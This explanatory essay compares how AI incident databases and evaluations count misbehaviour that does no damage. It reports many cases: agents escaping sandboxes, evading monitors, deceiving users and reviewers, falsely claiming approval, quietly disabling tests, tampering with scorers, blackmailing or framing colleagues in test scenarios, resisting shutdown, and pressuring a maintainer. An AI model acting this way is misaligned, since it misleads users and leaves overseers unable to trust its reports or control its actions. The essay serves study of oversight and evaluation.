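The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) explains that a near harm is behaviour that would have done harm if something else hadn't prevented it, and gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an apparently AI-generated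 sepsis alert reportedly prompted staff to give a dialysis patient potentially dangerous fluids, and a clinician stepped in.

In 2022 the editors added two categories, "issues" and "variants", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. Issues are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The editors added this category because their review queue had filled with reports that described a danger but no event, such as a finding that small changes to a street sign could fool an image-recognition program. Variants are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database, and editors group them under the original entry. They added this category because the number of incidents had more than doubled that year and they expected it to increase much faster with generative AI. An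 agent that sabotages a simulated project has produced an issue at most, because nothing in the real world came close to being damaged.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss is therefore a hazard for the OECD but an incident in the AI Incident Database. Paeth and colleagues planned to align their category of issues with the OECD's hazards, but this difference would remain because they count near misses as incidents, not issues.

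The OECD's definition of harm covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The last item, like a similar one in the EU's AI Act, doesn't require a loss, so the definition includes part of the rights-based view. But it covers only certain legal rights. The agent that invented its user's answers took over decisions that were hers to make, but it probably broke no such law.

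Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a third scheme in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). The scheme counts potential harm as "AI harm" but distinguishes it from harm that has occurred. It also distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they can't observe directly or which has no material effect. For example, a deleted file would be a tangible harm, while a loss of privacy would be intangible.

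By 2024, 214 entries in the AI Incident Database had CSET classifications. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators drew on their own cultural and personal experience. Annotators found it especially hard to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely happened or only might have. Harmless wrongs are likely to cause the same difficulty. If an agent enters a server and reads nothing important, an annotator has little to observe, and her answer will depend on whether she thinks an intrusion is harmful in itself.

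The Agent Incident Registry is the narrowest of these collections, since it covers only agents and similar autonomous systems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Separate fields record whether a real party suffered a real consequence and how the event came to light. For example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The registry classes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

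| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Taken at face value, the second row suggests that when an agent goes wrong by itself, it does harm 95% of the time. That is very unlikely. Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures reflect what people publish, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. Harmless failures mostly enter the registry because a researcher went looking for a weakness. (Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.)

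### One rejected code change under five schemes

Suppose an agent, with no instruction to attack anyone, submits a code change to a public software project. The change contains hidden malicious code. A maintainer finds the code while reading the change and rejects it, and nobody installs it.

The table classifies this event under the four schemes above and under the screening rule in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose about risk. The study pooled records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, then used a language model to discard any that didn't report harm.

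| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Near harm that the maintainer prevented |
| OECD | Hazard | Could plausibly have led to harm to property |
| CSET | Near miss, tangible harm | Damage to computers would have been observable, but none occurred |
| Agent Incident Registry | Safety failure, no real harm | No attacker prompted it, and nobody suffered the consequence |
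| *Whose Risks Count?* | Excluded | Keeps only harm that occurred |

The last row matters because many people will know these databases only through studies that reuse them. Sidhu and colleagues note that AIAAIC also includes events that could cause harm but haven't, so all three of the pooled collections contain some harmless events. The study removed them. That is reasonable for research on actual harms, but a reader who took the 1,901 incidents that remained for a list of everything that had gone wrong would not learn of the rejected code.

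These classifications also assume that the maintainer's lost time is too small to count as harm. If ten minutes of unpaid work is harm, the event is an incident under the OECD's definition, and the study might include it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the agents in AISI's test, one of which tried to get malicious code into a public project. According to its description, "no resulting real-world harm was identified". Yet the line naming the parties involved lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as people the system allegedly harmed. The most likely explanation is that the database uses a standard sentence with a space for harmed parties and no wording for those who were nearly harmed. Someone who counted victims from that line would therefore record three groups for an event with no identified harm.

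The OECD's monitor has a similar problem. Its entry on the same event listed the deception as a harm, although a failed attack looks like a hazard under the OECD's own definitions.

### A study that selected by conduct

With funding from AISI, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for scheming whether or not it did any damage. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), they collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chat.

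A cheap language model first removed clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, which left 183,420 posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. It scored harm separately, on a scale that starts at "none". "None" means that nobody needed to respond to any harm, "though response to the scheming behavior itself may have been warranted".

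A post needed a score of at least 5 out of 9 to count. A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot gives clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and that an ordinary mistake is a less likely explanation. The evidence may be partial, the behaviour may be minor, or the source may be slightly doubtful. The behaviour doesn't have to be both misaligned and covert, so many of the cases don't meet the researchers' definition of scheming. The researchers call the cases "scheming-related".

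There were 895 posts at or above the threshold. Some described the same event, including 112 about an agent deleting a user's emails. After the researchers merged these duplicates, 698 incidents remained, of which 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8.

Many recorded incidents did little or no damage. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, acknowledged the restriction in its reasoning and then wrote a file anyway. Another agent was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that most of the harm they found was limited, minor or easy to reverse. The worst harms were the hardest to attribute to scheming. For example, Google's Antigravity deleted the contents of a user's drive after being told to clear a cache, but it had apparently misunderstood the instruction.

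The incident that scored 8 began when an agent submitted a non-malicious code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released its instructions, which didn't explicitly ask for anything like this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count this as material harm to Shambaugh, but the score is high because the agent took several steps to pressure him into giving up his control over the project.

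### How far to trust the 698

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers measured agreement between ratings with weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, so the model agreed with their consensus about as well as they agreed with each other.

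This is good evidence that the rubric is usable, but weaker evidence that the total is accurate. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts reached the threshold. Because real cases are so rare, even a tiny error rate could make the count unreliable. If the model had wrongly passed one in 400 of the irrelevant posts, more than 450 of the 895 reports would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts couldn't detect such a small error rate. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should reduce false alarms but will also have removed some real cases.

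People can fake the screenshots, or crop out the instruction that explains the behaviour. Many X users work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. Employees who see misbehaviour at work often can't post about it. Users also can't report misbehaviour they don't notice, such as when an agent successfully deceives them.

The search for alarmed posts may still have favoured harmful cases, because people are more likely to post in alarm when an agent has deleted their photographs than when it has skipped a test. The researchers also excluded experiments. The UK incident involved real people but happened during a test, so it might not have qualified.

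Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about scheming can't easily explain the rise. But several new agents came out during those months, and more people were using them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that any raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. The same is true of counts of misconduct. If people had used agents three times as much and had been 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of misbehaviour, the count would have risen 4.8-fold with no change in how the agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their data can't separate these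 explanations.

The study's finding about other databases is better supported. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the study found, which the study attributes to the database's reliance on news stories, since these favour events with measurable harm and a human victim. Atherton's list of new entries supports this. The editors added 109 entries between February and April 2026, and Atherton grouped seven of them as failures of agents or similar workflow software. Five of the seven involved deleted data or a service outage. The other two were the matplotlib case and an agent that completed a task someone had set aside for a new contributor to learn from. The study found 319 incidents in about a month of the same period. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the study's standard of evidence is lower, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain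 such a large gap.

### Whether counting everything buries the grave cases

One objection to recording harmless misbehaviour is that there is too much of it. On 26 September 2026, Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Axios) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included sandbox escapes and attempts to get round monitoring. Some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

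By comparison, the AI Incident Database had reached only entry 1633 after almost six years. At 20 minutes each, 30,000 episodes would take an editor 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent alerts heavily burden the people who have to check them. A reader scrolling through thousands of refused commands could also easily miss the one that mattered.

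Recording only harmful events would shorten the list, but it is a poor solution because an event's seriousness often doesn't match the harm it caused. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a Tencent chatbot that reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with code. A filter for actual harm might keep this entry, since the insult presumably hurt someone's feelings, but it would discard a rejected attempt to put malicious code into software that millions of people use.

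Grouping similar events into one entry works better than recording each separately. Ten thousand attempts by one model to get past the same permission check could be a single entry with 10,000 variants. But a grouped entry doesn't show how often something happens unless it also gives a number. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Because some entries described harm to many people, they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

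An entry should also give the number of runs in which the misbehaviour could have happened. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts and a thousand would produce 15. The larger number sounds far more alarming, but the model would be behaving the same way.

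Companies could put most episodes in periodic reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, instead of a public database, but they would have to keep the full records. Aviation investigators could identify the 85 serious encounters near Reagan National only because radar data showed how far apart the aircraft were.

### Separate fields for conduct, potential harm and actual harm

An AI database could allow the same kind of selection by recording, for every event, what the agent did, how much harm that could have caused, and how much it did cause. Someone investigating deception could then sort events by conduct, an insurer could sort them by actual harm, and an engineer could use potential harm to decide which safeguard to fix first.

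The rejected code change would score high for conduct and potential harm, and close to zero for actual harm. Antigravity's deletion of the drive would score high for actual harm but low for conduct, if it was an honest mistake. A single severity score might rank the two events equally, although the first is a reason to work on the model's dispositions and the second may only require a confirmation step before large deletions.

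The existing schemes already contain most of these fields. CSET separates actual from potential harm, the Agent Incident Registry separates real harm from demonstrations, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues score conduct and harm separately. Their conduct score rises with both the seriousness of the behaviour and the strength of the evidence, so a blurry screenshot of serious misbehaviour can score lower than a clear transcript of minor misbehaviour. That works for deciding what to investigate, but a permanent record would need a separate field for confidence.

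Each field also needs an "unknown" option, so that undiscovered damage isn't recorded as no damage. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources didn't indicate whether a safeguard had worked.

Potential harm would be the hardest field to fill in because it depends on what would have happened if the maintainer had been less careful, and two sensible editors could give very different answers. Editors could make this easier by recording facts instead, such as how many people use the software and how many safeguards were left when the attempt failed. Databases would still miss events that companies don't disclose, whatever fields they include.

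Separate fields would also not settle the disagreement about harmless wrongs. An agent that lies to a maintainer has done something to him, and an editor must decide whether to record that only as conduct or also as actual harm. The OECD's definitions would count a violation of human rights as harm, while the registry's test is whether a real party suffered a consequence. Editors could avoid deciding by recording whom the agent deceived and whose permission it lacked as facts about its conduct. Readers who think a breach of a right is itself a harm could then add those cases to the total, and readers who disagree could leave them out.

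## How evaluations score misbehaviour that does no damage

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, scores them for overreach and deception but not for damage. The examples of overreach in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) are breaking out of a sandbox, getting round a safeguard and using resources the agent wasn't meant to have. Its examples of deception are lying to the user, discouraging people from looking into a false claim, and choosing a method because it is less likely to be detected.

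Each scale has four tiers, and an incident's tier depends on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, sets the exact score within the tier. For overreach, it considers how difficult a person would have found the same actions, and for deception, how difficult the deception would have been to detect reliably.

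Suppose an agent uses access its user gave it to delete her only copy of a thesis, knowing she wanted to keep it, and tells her straight away. Both scores would probably be low, despite the terrible loss. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox, looks around and covers its tracks would score much higher. This ranking makes sense because METR compiled the catalogue for a report on whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Those agents would have to exceed their scope and avoid detection, so a harmless escape may be a better warning than a damaging deletion. A harm theorist could accept both scales on these grounds.

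METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In 5, the agent took active steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. These numbers don't show how often agents behave this way. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. A company that published nothing would not be represented in this group. The other two came anonymously from companies taking part in METR's assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), these companies could withdraw silently and redact non-public information about themselves.

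Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* grades incidents by damage and labels the kind of misbehaviour separately. Of its 3,607 unverified user reports, 40.7% involved "no real damage" and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm.

### What a test can damage

In a fully simulated test, every model would score zero for real damage. Testers could score the simulated damage instead, but its size depends heavily on how they write the scenario. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, that asked an agent to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. If the scenario had given that team a backup, the same deletion would have done the team very little harm. So testers who want to compare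 models have to score what the agent did.

Cheating in a test can do real damage by making the result wrong. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Anyone who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated how well these models can hack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that checking for cheating slows evaluations down and that, in the worst case, cheating can invalidate them.

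On the harm-based view, there is good reason to count cheating that inflates a score as a failure, because it can make the published score wrong. That reason is weaker when the attempt fails or the testers discover it, since the score they publish will be correct.

### Whether a blocked attempt counts

AISI counts attempts at cheating, which it defines as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

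In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI's definition of cheating covers this blocked attempt. It also covers a model that takes a forbidden action and then gives up, but not one that considers cheating and decides against it, because that model has taken no forbidden action.

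In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming, instead measured how often models took covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". The study used 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments. The researchers put the models in situations where acting covertly would help them reach a goal, but didn't tell them to do it. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and its smaller o4-mini 8.7%. After the researchers trained both models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

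In one of these situations, the researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself deliberately doing badly on a test, and told it that the model would not be deployed if anyone found out. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that in rare cases o3 accepted a claim that nobody could check its reasoning, then falsely reported that the transcript showed no misbehaviour. By the study's definition, a false report should count as a covert action even if nobody believes it, because the model has already distorted the information. This matches Shiffrin's account of lying. A model that planned a false report but then told the truth would not have taken a covert action.

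Anthropic's sandbox figures seem to require a model to get further before its misbehaviour counts. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. On that wording, a refused request or an abandoned search would not count, but using outside credentials or files would, even if it did no harm. Anthropic also published a case in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it, although it rated the incident as low severity.

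Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so part of its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be chance. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. This description doesn't make clear whether an agent has cheated if it tries to edit the scorer's files and finds them locked. An agent that considers editing them and changes its mind presumably hasn't cheated.

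Whether an evaluation counts attempts or only successes could change how models rank. Suppose two models try to tamper with the scorer equally often, but one is a better programmer and succeeds twice as often. If only successes count, the worse programmer will look better behaved. As it improves at programming, its cheating rate will rise even if it is no more inclined to cheat. Counting attempts avoids most of this problem, although a very weak model might not find anything to attempt.

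Models can attempt misbehaviour far more often than they succeed at it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

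Blocked attempts can also have consequences when several agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In another experiment, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A tester who deleted rejected cheats from the record would miss what caused the later ones.

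The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives the usual reason for counting trivial cheating. Whether such cheating does point to larger problems depends partly on what models learn from cheating in training. There is also a statistical reason to record harmless attempts, which holds even if they never lead to anything worse.

### What 1,000 harmless runs show

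Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no damage. If the true rate of damaging runs were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* independent runs without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 damaging runs in a million.

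Suppose the logs show that the agent tried to do something damaging in 40 of those runs, and that a permission check blocked every attempt. The attempt rate is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 5.4%. But the check has been tested on only 40 attempts, so by the rule of three it may still let through up to 3/40, or 7.5%, of future attempts. Multiplying 4% by 7.5% gives 0.3%, the same limit as before. As long as nothing changes, counting the attempts hardly improves the forecast of damage.

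It makes a big difference once the company changes the check:

| Change to the permission check | Damaging runs per 1,000, if the company knows about the 40 attempts | Damaging runs per 1,000, if it knows only that there was no damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | At most about 3 | At most about 3 |
| A new check lets a fifth of attempts through | About 8 | Anywhere from 0 to 200 |
| The company removes the check | About 40 | Anywhere from 0 to 1,000 |

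The right-hand column is so vague because a clean record has two possible explanations. The agent may never attempt any misbehaviour, or it may attempt some in every run and be blocked by an excellent check. Removing the check would make no difference in the first case but would be disastrous in the second. The log of attempts distinguishes these cases. The log also helps if the company keeps the check but switches to a new model. If tests show that the new model makes attempts five times as often, the upper limit on damage rises from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

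These forecasts assume that every unblocked attempt does damage and that the agent makes attempts equally often whatever the check does. They also assume that the runs are independent. If all 40 attempts used the same command, the check has effectively passed only one test, and the 7.5% limit could be far too low for other commands.

The company also needs to record attempts separately from the check. If only the check logs them, an attempt that gets past it leaves no record, and the check will seem perfect however bad it is. Similarly, AISI knows its monitor may miss some cheating, so it treats its cheating rates as lower limits.

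### Apes, actors and contrived scenarios

All this assumes that testers can recognise an attempt. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and their AISI colleagues doubt that research on scheming has been careful enough about this. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, observers took it as a new phrase without working out how often such combinations would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

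Summerfield and colleagues think that contrived scenarios can lead AI models to act out a story. In a well-known test, a model playing a company's assistant learns from emails that an employee is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. The researchers who designed the test had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. A model that blackmails the employee may simply be continuing the story in the way the scenario suggests, so the result may not show how it would behave elsewhere.

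Researchers have told models to finish a set of tasks and also to shut down partway through, and have treated any failure to shut down as alarming. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as much over the desserts, its failure to shut down probably reflects confusion about its instructions rather than a drive to keep running.

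Summerfield and colleagues also object that graders read intention into what a model writes or does. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of a hack included making an unexpected move, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have just played badly. They do accept the study's conclusion about o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%.

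Some conduct can be scored with less guesswork about intention. For *EvilGenie* (2025), Lynch and Rosenfeld gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. To detect cheating, they checked whether the agent had edited the test files, ran extra tests it couldn't see, and asked a language model to judge. The language model worked very well in clear cases. AISI also now uses "cheating" without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. That is sensible, because models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. But intention is harder to set aside in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, because an action has to be deliberate to count as covert.

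Better controls have produced mixed results. Kouremetis repeated his hacking tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and again with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the strictest one. Much of the cheating therefore probably came from models treating anything not forbidden as allowed, as Summerfield and colleagues might have predicted. But misunderstood rules can't easily explain why eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instruction, or why four cheated more when told not to.

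The complaint about contrived scenarios applies most strongly to the most dramatic findings. METR says it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed the risk from AI companies' agents, and its catalogue leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

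Less dramatic misconduct happens without a contrived scenario. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of the real sessions in a public dataset. Transluce describes agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work, or that reasoned they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

A defender of contrived tests can reply that they are meant to find the worst a model might do, and that one example is enough to show a behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a tennis player who calls one good serve out could have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show that she cheats. They also object to accepting weaker evidence just because the stakes are high. That seems right, but a developer can still take precautions against a danger that is unlikely to be real.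 If there is a 5% chance that a model would sabotage a power station, the expected harm is reason enough to keep it away from one while researchers find out more.

### Models that suspect a test

Results from even a realistic scenario can be misleading if the model works out that it is being tested. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of samples before the training against covert action and 4.5% afterwards, while o4-mini's share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers removed such remarks from o3's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added them, it took fewer.

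o3 wrote more often that it might be in a test, but the increase is too small to explain most of its improvement. Its rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while the share of samples in which it mentioned a test rose by only 2.2 points. Even if all the extra samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for about a sixth of the fall. For o4-mini, such samples could account for up to 4.6 points of the 8.4-point fall. But a model might recognise a test without writing about it, and researchers cannot use its written reasoning to calculate how often this happens.

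OpenAI also tested the training on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but names the model's awareness of being tested as one possible factor. This awareness may also increase without any training against deception. During a separate training run meant only to improve a model's abilities, the share of samples that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

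A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that its targets were simulated. If a model recognises a test, its score could therefore understate its usual misbehaviour, if it is on its best behaviour, or overstate it, if it thinks its actions in the test don't matter.

Logs from real use largely avoid this problem, because most users aren't testing anything. But the logs lack the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The models in Transluce's data worked for different people on different tasks, and Transluce warns that comparisons between the models aren't reliable. A model might have a low rate of misconduct only because its users gave it easier work.

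## Harmless cheating in training, and whether it predicts worse conduct

Someone who cares only about damage still has a reason to count harmless cheating as a failure if it predicts harmful conduct. It might do so because learning to cheat changes how a model behaves elsewhere, or because a model that cheats already has some wider fault. Experiments have mostly tested the first possibility, because researchers can train one model to cheat, train a similar one not to, and compare them.

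### What reward hacking is

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that recognises palindromes, and supplies four test phrases. The model writes four lines of code, each of which checks for one of the phrases and returns the expected answer. The code answers "no" to anything else, so it passes all four tests but wrongly rejects "level". Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, quotes an example like this, and also a thank-you note that keeps repeating "grateful" and "wonderful" because the user had said she would score it by counting such words.

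Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at many tasks and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a fake palindrome function gets the same score as a real one, the training rewards both equally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations go wrong, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grading 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The review treats this result as suggestive only, since the test covers one family of models.

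### Three experiments from 2025

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this spread from a narrow fault to wide misconduct "emergent misalignment".

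*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups for models trained on insecure code. One group was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Neither group became broadly misaligned.

Insecure code isn't harmless, though, because an intruder could exploit it. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues avoided this problem by training four models on over a thousand examples of cheating at trivial tasks, such as the thank-you note. The models went on to cheat at new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Models trained on similar examples without the cheating did not become misaligned,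 but not every model that learned to cheat became misaligned.

In both experiments, the model learned to imitate bad examples that people or other models had written. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to how a developer might produce a cheating model by accident. The researchers told a model about several ways to cheat at programming tasks, either in its prompt or in documents it learned from. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products. One cheat was to end the program before any test could run, in a way that the scorer counted as success.

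At about the time the model learned to cheat in training, its scores on tests of other misconduct rose. In one test, a trading assistant learns from emails that its role will expand if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. In another, an assistant can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the assistant. The researchers also asked the model to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. When they prevented the model from cheating in training, this wider misconduct didn't appear.

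### Replications and failures in 2026

The clearest independent replication is by Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They trained five models this way and others on a version with the loopholes closed. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time. Unlike the models that never learned to cheat, they also became more misaligned on a combined measure that included the blackmail and false-accusation tests.

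AISI got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), which rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with four open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their average misalignment scores ranged only from about 2% to 15% in the runs the researchers list. Scores also varied widely between tests. The model with the highest average framed its colleague 71% of the time but disrupted the monitoring system only 3% of the time. It's hard to call this a general turn towards bad conduct. The researchers also had to correct the original grading, which had counted some gibberish and misreadings of the question as misaligned.

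In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating in training essentially did not spread to worse conduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both came to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before it started, and it learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's misconduct tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before the training.

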